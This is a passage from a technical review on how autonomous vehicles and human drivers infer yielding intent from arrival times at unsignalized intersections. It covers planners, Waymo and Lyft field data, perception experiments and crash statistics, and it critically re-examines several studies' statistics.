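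Some newer planners don't estimate whether another driver will yield. The planner in *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (Costa, Cerrito and colleagues, 2026) predicts that every relevant car will keep its speed, and penalizes any path that would bring the AV to the crossing while another car is near it. It then chooses the path with the lowest total penalty, which may involve slowing, stopping or going ahead. When another driver brakes, the planner's next prediction puts that car at the crossing later, and the penalty shifts to match. The AV therefore responds to yielding only as fast as the other car's speed changes. Once a driver who should yield has stopped, the planner ignores that car.

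### Arrival times in learned planners

Learned systems find the relation between timing and yielding from examples or by trial and error. *Autonomous Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (Al-Sharman, Edes and colleagues, 2023), a review of such systems, lists TTI among the simple indices for inferring a driver's intention, alongside methods that learn from data. The two approaches overlap in practice because learned models often receive the distances and speeds from which TTI is calculated.

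*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (Mertens, Ruof and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network with only four inputs, the distance and speed of the driver who has to yield and of the driver with priority. The network learns from drone recordings of a crossing in Aachen, Germany, where the label for each moment is whether the driver who had to yield eventually went first. Mertens and colleagues include that driver's speed and distance because many drivers who have to yield are still moving, and a fixed critical gap suits only those who have stopped.

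The recordings illustrate a practical limit on such labels. The drone's view covered only 35 m of the main road on each side, so a car at 50 km/h appeared just 2.5 s before reaching the crossing, while drivers often decide on gaps of 4 to 6 s. Mertens and colleagues filled in the missing approach by assuming that each car had travelled at constant speed for the previous 6 s. If a driver had slowed down to let someone in before entering the drone's view, the reconstructed approach would not show it.

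Zhou, Hang and Sun (2025), in *Recognizing Intentions of Conflicting Vehicles and Analyzing of Intention Consistency*, turn arrival times into an acceleration. They ask what constant acceleration the other car would need in order to reach the conflict point at the same moment as one's own car:

a = 2(d − vT) / T²

Here d and v are the other car's distance and speed, and T is one's own time to the conflict point. From A's point of view, B would have to accelerate at 2 × (32 − 8 × 3) / 3² = 1.8 m/s² to arrive when A does. From B's point of view, A would have to decelerate at 1.25 m/s². Both numbers are reasons for A to go first. Like required deceleration, the measure grows rapidly near the crossing, so the same arrival offset becomes a stronger reason to yield as the cars get closer.

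Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which car would go first from the two parts of this fraction, using the recorded order as the label. They used left turns across oncoming traffic at a signalised intersection in Shanghai, where turning drivers had no green phase of their own, and at four unsignalised crossings in Germany. For encounters between two cars, the classifier was right for about 96 to 97 per cent of recorded moments in Shanghai and 86 to 89 per cent in Germany. These figures include the last moments before the conflict point, when the order is nearly settled, so accuracy at a useful distance would be lower.

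They also applied the classifier from both drivers' points of view, to find situations where both would expect to go first or both would expect to yield. In Shanghai, these conflicts occurred when the two cars would arrive at nearly the same time, as if neither driver had priority. In Germany, both views agreed that the turning driver should go first only when that driver had a lead. Even then, between 20 and 60 per cent of turning drivers waited in part of that range. Once either car was within 2 s of the conflict point, the two drivers' expectations matched the eventual order in at least 95 per cent of cases on average. An AV trained in one city would apply that city's balance of priority in the other, where the same arrival times would lead to a different outcome.

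In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions in a simulation and learns to collect as much reward as possible. If the only safety signal is a large penalty for a collision, the software learns slowly, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a narrow escape from a comfortable crossing. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (Dong and Guo, 2025) therefore trains a second network to predict the longer-term risk of a collision from recent situations and decisions, and includes that prediction in the reward at every step. Arrival times influence the reward indirectly, through each car's distance and speed. The reward also encourages cars to accelerate if they have waited longer than others.

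Dong and Guo found that both safety and traffic flow improved in simulation. However, the same learned policy controls every car within 30 m of the intersection. The cars respond to one another, but none drives like a person. The policy therefore learns to coordinate with copies of itself, which is a different problem from handling a human driver who arrives second and doesn't yield.

Designers can also use timing to create more varied drivers for tests. *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (Li, Temmen and colleagues, 2026) labels each roundabout entry with how close the entering car's arrival time comes to that of a circulating car, and when the two are closest. A generator trained on recorded traffic then produces entering cars, and designers can adjust how much these slow down in response. Turning the response down leaves less time between the cars,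 which makes the test harder. The label measures how much need there was to yield, not whether the driver did, so it can be assigned without guessing intent. However, the generated cars follow a path fixed in advance and would not respond to an AV that did something unexpected.

### How the AV's own speed changes the forecast

Most of these methods predict what the other driver will do and then choose an action for the AV, but the other driver is also watching the AV. Suppose A accelerates or brakes for one second while B keeps its speed. The table gives the new arrival offset and the probability that A goes first, using the invented logistic curve from earlier with a slope of 1.5 per second and no bias.

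| A's acceleration during the first second | Arrival offset afterwards | Probability that A goes first |
|---|---|---|
| +1 m/s² | 1.23 s | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1.00 s | 0.82 |
| −1 m/s² | 0.72 s | 0.75 |
| −3 m/s² | −0.07 s | 0.47 |

One second of comfortable braking eliminates A's lead. If A's planner brakes as a precaution because B has an 18 per cent chance of proceeding, it raises that chance to about 50 per cent. If B then proceeds, the braking will seem justified, although B might well have yielded had A kept its speed. The effect on a real driver could be larger, because braking can also look like an offer to yield.

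This also changes the value of slowing down to learn more. In the cost example, slowing slightly had an expected cost of 8.4, against 10 for stopping, assuming B's probability of yielding stayed at 0.6. If slowing lowered that probability to 0.5, the expected cost would be 9.5, and at 0.45 it would be just over 10, so A would do better to stop straight away. A POMDP can include this effect only if its model of the other driver responds to the AV's speed, and planning further ahead won't correct errors in that model.

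Accelerating has the opposite effect: it makes B more likely to yield, but it also makes it harder for A to stop in time if B does not. After accelerating at 1 m/s² for one second, A would need to brake at 3.1 m/s² to stop before the zone, compared with 2.5 m/s² if it had kept its speed.

*Modelling Dynamic Scenes at Unsignalised Road Intersections* argues that predicting each vehicle separately distorts estimates of collision risk even in very common situations, so badly that they are unusable for driver assistance. The 2013 model by Lefèvre and colleagues instead links the vehicles through the time gap. If a car with priority slows down, it arrives later and leaves a longer gap, so the model assigns a lower probability that the other driver should stop and a higher probability that the other driver intends to go. The network by Mertens and colleagues allows influence in only one direction,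 because it assumes drivers with priority react only to cars ahead of them in their own lane. It therefore cannot represent a driver with priority who slows down to let someone in, which Zhou and colleagues describe as common.

Some planners deliberately use the AV's speed as a signal. Leyer and colleagues have the AV slow down between 40 and 10 m from the crossing, well before it needs to, partly so that drivers with priority can tell it will yield. To keep the signal steady, they let the AV change its decision only once in each of the two zones. Zhou and colleagues propose going further. When it is unclear who should go first, their AV would adjust its arrival time to settle the order quickly. It would check whether it could get through first by accelerating comfortably, and yield if not.

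Neither group tested its signal on human drivers. In the experiment with coupled driving simulators, even human drivers sometimes misread each other's changes of speed, which gives some reason for caution. Learned forecasts have a related gap, because their data come from encounters between people and so show only how drivers respond to the speeds that human drivers choose. An AV that brakes earlier or holds back longer than people do soon gets into situations that the recordings hardly cover, and its forecast is least reliable when its own behaviour has had the most influence.

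## Automated vehicles observed at all-way-stop crossings

Only real traffic can show whether drivers treat an AV as they treat each other. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines this question using recordings published by the robotaxi operator Waymo and the ride-hailing company Lyft. It covers only all-way stops, where no road has priority.

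### Finding the encounters

The recordings come with detailed maps but no list of all-way stops, so Rahmani and colleagues searched the maps for stop signs and grouped signs that all lay within 45 m of one another. A group counted as an all-way stop if it had at least three signs, with one on every approach, which rules out crossings with a priority road. A preprint of the same study (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) calls these crossings uncontrolled, although every driver faces a stop sign.

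Two vehicles from different lanes counted as a conflict if the post-encroachment time (PET), the measured time between them at the conflict point, was under 10 s and at least one had changed speed by more than 3 m/s. The 5 s limit used in an earlier study would have excluded many encounters in which an AV went second. There were 1,185 crossing conflicts, in which the vehicles left in different lanes, and 1,424 merging conflicts, in which they left in the same lane.

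The speed rule excludes few pairs at an all-way stop, because a driver who slows from 15 km/h to a stop meets it. The 2,609 pairs may therefore include some in which neither vehicle had to yield to the other, because the second was still some distance away when the first one left.

### Who went second, and how long they took

The table gives the average results for crossing conflicts. The peak required deceleration is the highest value that the second vehicle reached before the first cleared the conflict point.

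| First, then second | Waymo data: pairs | PET | Peak required deceleration | Lyft data: pairs | PET | Peak required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 283 | 4.08 s | 0.53 m/s² | 456 | 4.68 s | 0.61 m/s² |
| Human, AV | 142 | 5.33 s | 0.39 m/s² | 93 | 7.35 s | 0.65 m/s² |
| AV, human | 149 | 3.83 s | 0.69 m/s² | 62 | 3.85 s | 0.88 m/s² |

Waymo's vehicles took 1.25 s longer to follow a human driver than the human drivers around them did, and Lyft's took 2.67 s longer. Comparing each company's vehicles with the human drivers around them is fairer than comparing the two companies directly, because the recordings come from different places and the human drivers in them differ by 0.6 s.

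Rahmani and colleagues describe this as a larger safety margin, but much of the PET at an all-way stop is the time a car needs to pull away. For example, if the second car stands 8 m from the conflict point and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it needs 3.3 s to get there. With 0.8 s to react, its PET is 4.1 s even if the driver doesn't hesitate. Lyft's vehicles accelerated from a standstill at about 1.0 m/s² on average when they went second, which would take 4.0 s over the same distance. In this example, more than 3 s of Lyft's 7.35 s would be waiting before the vehicle moved. That wait delays everyone behind the vehicle but adds little safety once the other car has gone.

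The number of pairs in each row also gives some indication of who gave way, although Rahmani and colleagues say little about this. In crossing conflicts with human drivers, Waymo vehicles went first in 51 per cent of cases and Lyft vehicles in 40 per cent. In merging conflicts, the shares were 74 and 44 per cent. The 10 s limit probably makes Lyft's shares slightly too high, since it excludes the cases where a vehicle waited longest. The counts don't show who reached the stop line first, so they can't show how often either vehicle gave up its turn.

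Rahmani and colleagues also suggest that AVs make human drivers more consistent. The Lyft data fit this, since the standard deviation of PET among human drivers going second was 1.28 s behind an AV and 2.18 s behind another human. In the Waymo data the two were nearly the same, at 1.46 s and 1.52 s. The Lyft data also contain several times as many human pairs as pairs with an AV, so the human pairs may come from a wider variety of crossings, which could explain some of their larger spread.

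### Human drivers behind an AV

Human drivers who went second had a higher required deceleration when an AV went first than when another human did, by 0.16 m/s² in the Waymo data and 0.27 m/s² in the Lyft data. Both differences are statistically significant. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers can't tell whether the AV is yielding or proceeding, so they hesitate and brake late. They find it paradoxical that AVs keep larger margins themselves but may put the people around them at risk.

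The study's summary swaps the labels at this point. The rest of the study uses "HV–AV" for a human-driven vehicle going first and an AV second, but the summary uses it for human drivers who follow AVs. Read literally, the summary would mean that AVs going second had to brake harder, but in the Waymo data they had the lowest values of all.

Even the highest average, 0.88 m/s², is less than a third of the 3 m/s² used earlier for comfortable braking. These averages are of the deceleration that would have been needed to stop, so actual braking may have been gentler.

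A driver can reach such a value without any confusion. If the car from the earlier example, standing 8 m from the conflict point, pulls away at 1.5 m/s² while the AV is still clearing the crossing, then after 3 m it is moving at 3 m/s with 5 m left, and its required deceleration is 3² / (2 × 5) = 0.9 m/s². A driver who is sure that the AV will keep going might well do this, and so might one who is merely impatient with it. The shorter PETs behind AVs also fit this explanation. Distinguishing confusion from an early start would require knowing whether the peak came while the driver was braking towards the stop line or pulling away from it, and the averages don't separate these cases.

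Crash records give some indication of whether AVs confuse the drivers behind them. Rahmani and colleagues point to reports that link unexpected AV behaviour to rear-end collisions. But in *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, found that driverless Waymos were rear-ended 40 per cent less often per mile than human-driven cars. Because this result covers all roads except freeways, it doesn't rule out confusion at stop signs, but it makes the paradox less worrying, at least for Waymo.

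### Drivers who seem to arrive later but go first

To find drivers who pushed ahead, Rahmani and colleagues used the arrival offset, which they call time advantage. At every moment of the approach, they subtracted the time to intersection of the vehicle that eventually went first from the other vehicle's. The result is positive when the vehicle that went first was also on course to arrive first, and negative when it was on course to arrive second. In the negative case, it must have gained the lead later, perhaps by accelerating or by refusing to slow down until the other gave way.

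In the distributions, they saw negative values more often when a human driver went ahead of a Lyft than ahead of a Waymo. They concluded that drivers take advantage of Lyft's vehicles more, probably because these are more conservative, and thought that Waymo's vehicles negotiate much as people do. This is plausible, and the counts of who went first also support it, but the offsets are weaker evidence than they seem.

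Time to intersection is misleading for a car at a stop line, just as it is in an entry threshold. Suppose a human driver has stopped 8 m from the conflict point and is starting to roll at 1 m/s, while an AV is still 20 m away at 5 m/s. The human's time to intersection is 8 s and the AV's is 4 s, so the offset is −4 s. The human stopped first and has the right to go, but this measure implies that they jumped the queue. Such misleading offsets will be more common the longer an AV takes to reach its own stop line, so a slow approach could produce Lyft's negative values even if nobody took advantage of it.

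The statistical tests, which compare the offsets in encounters where the AV went second with those where it went first, also need careful interpretation. For crossing conflicts, the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) was 13 percentage points for Waymo (p = 0.825) and 18 points for Lyft (p below 0.001). Rahmani and colleagues interpret the Waymo result as similarity and the Lyft result as a clear difference.

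A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, which is common when there are few data. The Waymo and Lyft tests seem to have used very different amounts of data. With one value for each of the 142 and 149 Waymo encounters, a difference of 13 points would give a p-value of about 0.15. The published 0.825 fits groups of only about 45 values. For Lyft, one value for each of the 93 and 62 encounters would give about 0.16, and a p-value below 0.001 requires more than 200 values per group. The Lyft test must therefore have treated many moments from the same encounter as independent.

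If both tests had used one value per encounter, the two companies' crossing results would have looked similar. But the difference in Lyft's merging conflicts was 25 points, which would still be significant with 190 and 151 encounters.

Required deceleration gives little support to the claim that human drivers bullied Lyft's automated vehicles. When the automated vehicles went second in a crossing conflict, their required deceleration averaged 0.65 m/s², only slightly above the 0.61 m/s² for human drivers who went second behind other human drivers. In merging conflicts, the automated vehicles' average was lower than the human drivers'.

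Location may matter as well. Lyft recorded its data in Palo Alto, California. Waymo's dataset covers six cities in four states, though Rahmani and colleagues say they used data from a single state. Even the encounters between two human drivers took place within sight of an AV, because an AV's sensors recorded them.

### Do drivers accept shorter gaps in front of an AV?

Experiments can test exploitation more directly, because the researcher controls what the driver sees and knows. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. In a field test by Soni and colleagues, drivers thought it safe to merge at a significantly shorter gap in front of a car they took to be automated, and the gap shrank further after they heard good things about AVs. Trende and colleagues told drivers in a simulator that AVs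 would try to avoid collisions. The drivers accepted gaps in front of AVs more often than in front of human-driven cars, even though the two drove similarly. Ma and Zhang found that aggressive and moderate drivers said they were more likely to take advantage of an AV, while defensive drivers made no distinction.

In at least two of these studies, people's beliefs about AVs contributed to the result. Reddy and colleagues told their participants nothing about how the AVs would behave. They analysed data from 95 people who drove through simulated T-junctions, stopping at a stop sign on the minor road before entering the main road, which had priority. The gaps between main-road vehicles varied randomly from 3 to 10 s, regardless of whether the next vehicle was automated. In some drives half the traffic was automated, and in some of those the AVs were yellow so that drivers could recognise them.

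Participants had already met the same kinds of vehicle on a motorway and a regional road. The AVs drove 1.5 s behind other cars for one group ("less defensive") and 3.5 s behind for another ("more defensive"). Any effect of driving style at the junction therefore came from what participants remembered.

Reddy and colleagues report that when AVs were less defensive and drivers could recognise them, people were more willing to enter in front of a human-driven car than in front of an AV. The pattern in their coefficients is more complicated. The probabilities of entering, averaged over driver groups and drive order, are as follows.

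| Gap | In front of a recognisable AV | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 11% | 20% |
| 6.9 s | 37% | 37% |
| 9 s | 78% | 60% |

Drivers were warier of AVs when the gap was short and more willing to go in front of them when it was long. If drivers were exploiting AVs, they should go first more often mainly in short gaps, where doing so relies on the other vehicle to make room, but they were more cautious there. This result is tentative because the two terms it depends on narrowly miss the usual level of significance (p = 0.063 and 0.054). In traffic with more defensive AVs, the best model included only the length of the gap.

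Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that drivers exploit AVs when they have reason to expect them to yield. People who have just watched AVs follow other cars fairly closely may not expect that. If so, a forecast fitted to one company's vehicles could fail for another's, and could go out of date as drivers learn what to expect.

Reddy and colleagues then used their models in a traffic simulation with 600 vehicles an hour on the main road and 200, all human-driven, on the minor one. Delays on the minor road grew with the share of AVs. Simulations that left out the drivers' adaptation underestimated those delays by up to 75 per cent. Delays were largest with AVs that were recognisable and less defensive, and with more defensive AVs when there were many of them. In the second case, the spacing between vehicles may be part of the cause. At 600 vehicles an hour the average interval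 is 6 s, and if most vehicles keep at least 3.5 s behind the one in front, fewer long gaps are left to enter. The experiment had a 50 per cent share of AVs, so the results for 25 and 75 per cent assume that drivers would choose in the same way at those shares.

### The two fleets since then

Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, in 2021, so the Lyft results describe vehicles that are no longer developed under that name. The results are still useful as an example of how very cautious driving affects surrounding traffic.

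Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). By the end of June, its vehicles had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The dataset that Rahmani and colleagues used dates from April 2024 at the latest and contains only Jaguar I-PACE cars. Waymo has since introduced a newer generation of its driving system and begun testing it on a Hyundai. New recordings are needed to determine whether the present vehicles still take 1.25 s longer than people to follow another car through an all-way stop.

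Most of the published evidence on the newer driving is crash statistics, and these are favourable. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower, but the difference varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 76 per cent for Phoenix and 35 per cent for San Francisco. Waymo's rate was also lower for T-bone crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another, as Teoh explained in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

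In its own analysis, Waymo reported 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles. This figure includes intersections with traffic lights, where a vehicle can avoid many crashes by never running a red light, without predicting anybody's intent.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, separates the kinds of crash more finely and includes other operators, mainly Waymo's former competitor Cruise. Because most operators don't publish their mileage, Jang compared each type's share of all crashes instead of its rate per mile. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes count as reportable. If Waymo's overall crash rate is 68 per cent lower than the human rate, its rate for these crashes would be very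 roughly 7 to 15 per cent of the human one. The true figure could be well outside this range, because the two studies differ in their fleets and human comparison groups, and a language model sorted the driverless crashes into types from the operators' descriptions.

Jang also compared how often AVs and human-driven vehicles were stationary when they crashed. In collisions between vehicles on straight crossing paths, the AV was stationary in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Where one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42 and 5 per cent. Some of these AVs had presumably stopped to let the other vehicle go, and some may have stopped halfway across when they should have kept moving. Both count as stationary, so working out which driver misread the other would require data from the seconds before the crash.

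## When arrival times mislead about intent

### Cars that are standing or changing speed

A car standing at a crossing has an infinite time to intersection (TTI), whether it is waiting for somebody or about to pull out. TTI misleads even before the car stops, because it grows without limit as the speed falls. A car 8 m from the conflict zone has a TTI of 2 s at 4 m/s, 8 s at 1 m/s and 80 s at 0.1 m/s. If two cars are both standing at an all-way stop, their arrival offset is undefined because both TTIs are infinite.

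Including acceleration repairs part of this. A car at distance d with speed v and constant acceleration a arrives after

T = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a

Researchers call an arrival time second-order if it takes into account a car's acceleration as well as its speed. A car that is 8 m away, has just begun to roll at 1 m/s and is accelerating at 1.5 m/s² has a second-order arrival time of 2.7 s, compared with 8 s if its speed is assumed constant.

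The formula also covers braking, when a is negative. If car B from the earlier example (32 m away at 8 m/s) brakes at 0.8 m/s², it arrives after 5.5 s. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², the number under the root is negative and B has no arrival time, because it stops 10.7 m short of the zone. The formula therefore distinguishes slowing from stopping in the same way as comparing B's braking with the required deceleration.

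Second-order time-to-collision (TTC) applies the same idea to both vehicles to calculate when their bodies would touch. In *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration*, Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues (2025) point out that several earlier versions work only for cars on a straight line. Another version, by Ward and colleagues, covers two dimensions but keeps the acceleration pointing in the same direction, which is wrong for a turning car. Nick Zinat Matin's team instead assumes the driver holds the steering wheel at a fixed angle and keeps constant pressure on the accelerator or brake. The resulting curves are too complicated for a simple formula, so the team wrote a search algorithm to find the collision time. In simulations and recorded traffic, their version gave more accurate collision times than the constant-speed one, especially when a vehicle was turning.

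But acceleration is harder to measure than speed. If each speed reading has a typical error of 0.3 m/s, an acceleration calculated from two readings half a second apart has a typical error of about 0.8 m/s². For the car that has just begun to roll, the estimated arrival time could then be anywhere from about 2.2 to 3.7 s, which is still far better than 8 s. For a car that has not moved at all, the acceleration is zero and the formula cannot give an arrival time, so an observer has to use the order in which the cars stopped.

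Drivers also don't keep their acceleration constant. In *Modified-Emergency Index (MEI)*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,548 recorded conflicts between an automated vehicle (AV) and another road user. In one, an AV turning left met a human-driven car going straight. The human driver accelerated for 0.6 s, apparently to compete for the right of way, and then braked to yield. During that 0.6 s, anyone who assumed the acceleration would continue would have been more confident that the driver meant to go first than someone who assumed constant speed, and would have been wrong.

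Johnsson and Laureshyn, citing van der Horst's 1990 work, argue that assuming constant acceleration tends to make predictions less realistic. For example, a driver approaching a turn brakes for a while and then stops braking, because of the shape of the road. They prefer to predict from the recorded paths of earlier road users who made the same manoeuvre freely. They treat each similar path as a possible future and pair the paths of the two road users, which gives the share of pairs that end in a collision and the average TTC for those pairs. This method suits a fixed site with a camera, but an AV that reaches a crossing for the first time has no such recordings. For that AV, second-order time is probably the better choice for the second or so after a car starts to move.

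### Offsets that already contain the decision

An arrival offset is meant to help predict a driver's decision, but it changes as soon as the driver acts on that decision. In the earlier example, car A leads B by 1.0 s. Suppose B brakes at 1.5 m/s² for one second while A keeps its speed. B is then 24.75 m away and travelling at 6.5 m/s, so it is 3.8 s from arriving, while A is 2.0 s from arriving. The offset has grown to 1.8 s. On the invented logistic curve used earlier, A's probability of going first rises from 0.82 to 0.94 only because B's driver has started to yield.

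This can badly distort a fitted model. Suppose a hundred drivers in B's position decide by tossing a coin, and those who yield brake as above. At the start, every offset is 1.0 s, so the offsets can't predict who will yield. One second later, the yielding drivers have offsets of 1.8 s and the others still have 1.0 s, so a model fitted at that moment would separate the two groups perfectly. A researcher might wrongly conclude that these drivers yielded because they were well behind, although the extra 0.8 s came from their braking.

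This need not matter for a pure forecast, since braking is good evidence of yielding if it comes early enough to be useful. It matters when researchers interpret the slope as the effect of timing on the decision. It also matters when a planner uses a slope fitted to late measurements to predict yielding from offsets early in the approach, before anyone has braked, because its predictions will then be far too confident.

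Measuring the offset before either driver begins to react avoids this problem, but it requires knowing when the reaction begins. Johnsson and Laureshyn estimate that moment by comparing each path with those of unhindered road users. At the Spanish site, which they had not used for tuning, their algorithm on average placed the reaction 0.1 s earlier than the observers did. But its errors had a standard deviation of 0.8 s, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 s for the individual observers, and ranged from 2.3 s too early to 1.2 s too late. The agreement score was still at least 0.95, because this kind of score is high whenever ratings vary much more between clips than between raters.

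If the algorithm estimates the start of braking too late, the measured offset includes some of the effect of braking. For example, if it put the start of B's braking 1.2 s too late, the offset would be 2.0 s instead of 1.0 s. Measuring the offset about a second before the estimated start would avoid most of this error. Measuring too early does little harm, because both road users are still moving freely at that point.

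The method fails when a road user is already reacting to somebody else. In one recording, a turning car brakes for a cyclist and then again for a second cyclist behind the first. The algorithm wrongly assigns the first braking to the encounter with the second cyclist. After the first braking, the car no longer moves like an unhindered one, so the algorithm can't detect the second reaction.

Chains of reactions are more common in dangerous encounters. Johnsson and Laureshyn reviewed the recordings by eye and found that 81 per cent of the 417 everyday encounters involved only one interaction, compared with 60 per cent of 142 conflicts. In 16 per cent of the conflicts, a road user already counted as evading when they entered the scene, so the algorithm could not make a prediction. More reference paths would help with unusual manoeuvres, such as turning from the wrong lane, but not with chains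 of reactions, which somebody has to check on the video.

### What people perceive

So far the arrival times have come from measured distances and speeds. But road users act on the arrival times they perceive, and their errors are systematic. Most of the experiments described here put participants in a pedestrian's position, so the numbers may not apply to drivers.

Wessels and Oberfeld (2024), in *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians’ visual time-to-collision estimation*, had 26 people stand at a virtual kerb. A car approached for three seconds and vanished, and the participants pressed a trigger when they thought it would have reached them. In half the trials, the car accelerated at 2 m/s² for the last 1.5 s before it vanished. Participants largely ignored the acceleration, giving about the same estimates as they did for constant-speed cars that vanished at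 the same distance and speed.

The error that follows from judging in this way is

perceived time − true time = a × (true time)² / (2v)

A car that is accelerating at 2 m/s², travels at 20.8 km/h and is really 2.5 s away would seem to be 3.6 s away. At 50.8 km/h, the same car would seem to be 2.9 s away. The error grows with the square of the time left and is largest at low speed, which describes a car pulling away from a stop line. (The participants' estimates rose less steeply with distance than the formula implies, so the formula gives the pattern better than the size.)

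People's estimates of arrival time therefore contain the same error as the simple TTI. Second-order time is better for predicting when a car will arrive, but first-order time may be better for predicting what somebody watching that car will do.

This happens partly because people are slow to notice changes in speed. In the studies that Wessels and Oberfeld cite, people noticed that an object was accelerating only after it had gained roughly 15 to 25 per cent of its initial speed. If the same holds for braking, A's driver would notice only after B had lost 1.2 to 2 m/s, which takes 0.8 to 1.3 s at 1.5 m/s².

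A light band around the windscreen that lit up whenever the car accelerated removed most of the error, mainly at the lower speed, even though it did not show how strongly the car was accelerating. In earlier experiments by the same group, the sound of a combustion engine also helped. The sound of an electric car helped less, and training with feedback did not teach people to tell accelerating cars from cars moving at a constant speed.

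Vehicle size and speed also bias judgements of arrival time. In *Time to Arrival Estimates, (Pedestrian) Gap Acceptance and the Size Arrival Effect*, Petzoldt, Ngoc and Bogda showed 27 students short videos of six approaching vehicles, from a motorcycle to a truck, at 30 and 50 km/h. The students judged that larger vehicles would arrive sooner, and generally wanted longer gaps in front of them. They overestimated arrival time more, or underestimated it less, at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, and accepted shorter gaps at the higher speed. This may be one reason drivers also accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars.

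The motorcycle was an exception because it was the smallest vehicle, yet at 50 km/h the students wanted a longer gap in front of it than in front of either car. They also rated it more dangerous than any other vehicle except the truck, so fear may have influenced their choices separately from perceived time. The analysis left out six students who refused every gap in front of the truck or the bus, which probably makes the effect of size look smaller than it was. Petzoldt and colleagues cite observations in real traffic in which drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of motorcycles and smaller cars.

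A forecast can allow for these biases by including speed and vehicle type as separate terms next to the offset, but misread intent is harder to allow for. In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) showed 30 people in a pedestrian simulator an approaching driverless car and asked whether it was stopping for them or keeping its speed. Many mistook a low speed for yielding. When the car kept a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90 per cent thought at first that it was giving way if it started 6 s away, and 65 per cent did if it started 3 s away.

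In the crossing task, participants were more cautious with slow cars. When the car started 6 s away, they crossed early in about 52 per cent of trials if it was travelling at 25 km/h and in 69 per cent at 55 km/h. A faster car that is 6 s away is also farther away, and Tian and colleagues conclude that people who cross early judge the size of the gap and pay little attention to whether the car is yielding. Only those who had let the first opportunity pass seemed to watch the car's behaviour. A model of these people would therefore need to use timing and distance early in the approach and signs of yielding later.

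Participants recognised yielding better when the car braked early and gently than when it held its speed and braked late and harder. Their answers also varied with a visual cue, which is how quickly the optical counterpart of TTI runs down. This counterpart is the size of the car's image divided by how fast it grows. For TTI itself, the rate is

change in TTI per second = −1 + actual braking / (2 × required deceleration)

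At constant speed, TTI falls by one second per second. If the driver brakes just hard enough to stop at the edge of the zone, it falls by half a second per second. For B, which has a required deceleration of 1.0 m/s², braking at 1.5 m/s² gives a rate of change of −0.25. The higher the rate, the more often participants said the car was stopping. However, the rate does not explain why participants recognised early braking better, because they did so even when the rates were similar. An AV could use the rate as evidence of yielding and keep the offset from before the braking as a separate input, so that it does not count the same braking twice.

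### Drivers who look the same from outside

If B holds its speed when it should yield, its driver may have decided to go first or may not have seen A. Suppose that 20 per cent of drivers in B's position are determined to go first, 5 per cent are inattentive, and neither group brakes. Seeing B hold its speed makes both explanations more likely in the same proportion, so the odds stay at four to one however long A's driver watches. Only behaviour that is more common in one group than the other, such as glancing towards A, would change those odds.

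A determined driver is watching A and may still brake if A keeps going, while an inattentive driver will not respond to changes in A's speed. Sounding the horn might alert the inattentive driver, but the determined driver already knows A is there. When A cannot tell which kind of driver it is facing, it has to be able to stop before the zone.

Kovácsová, de Winter and Hagenzieker (2019), in *What will the car driver do?*, measured how early people can recognise that a driver will not yield, whatever the reason. They collected videos from cyclists' cameras of four near misses and five crashes in which a car failed to give way. In an online survey, 1,030 people watched the clips, which froze at one of five moments, and said whether they thought the driver would let the cyclist cross first.

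| Clip froze before the car entered the cyclist's path by | Correct, near misses | Correct, crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 s | 57% | 27% |
| 0.97 s | 64% | 34% |
| 0.70 s | 72% | 43% |
| 0.43 s | 73% | 53% |
| 0.17 s | 81% | 66% |

Most viewers predicted the crashes correctly only when it was too late for the cyclists to stop. By the researchers' estimates of the cyclists' speed and average braking, none of the nine could have stopped in time even from the earliest freeze, though slowing might have prevented some of the collisions. Viewers did worst on a crash in which the car rolled slowly onto the cycle path. Those who gave low speed or braking as a reason for their answer were more often wrong, while those who cited high speed or acceleration were more often right. As in the simulator, people seem to assume a slow car is giving way.

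Viewers who relied on the cyclist's right of way were also more often wrong, but this was guaranteed because the driver failed to yield in all nine clips. On a real street, where most drivers yield, these viewers would usually be right. The researchers selected the clips by what the car did, so the clips can't show whether a driver overlooked the cyclist or saw the cyclist and went anyway.

Waiting is just as ambiguous. In another conflict that Cheng and colleagues describe, an AV went straight through a crossing and the human-driven car from its right entered 8.2 s after the AV had left. That post-encroachment time is longer than in 99 per cent of their cases. The driver may have been very patient, or a traffic signal or some other obstacle may have caused the delay. The data don't record the cause.

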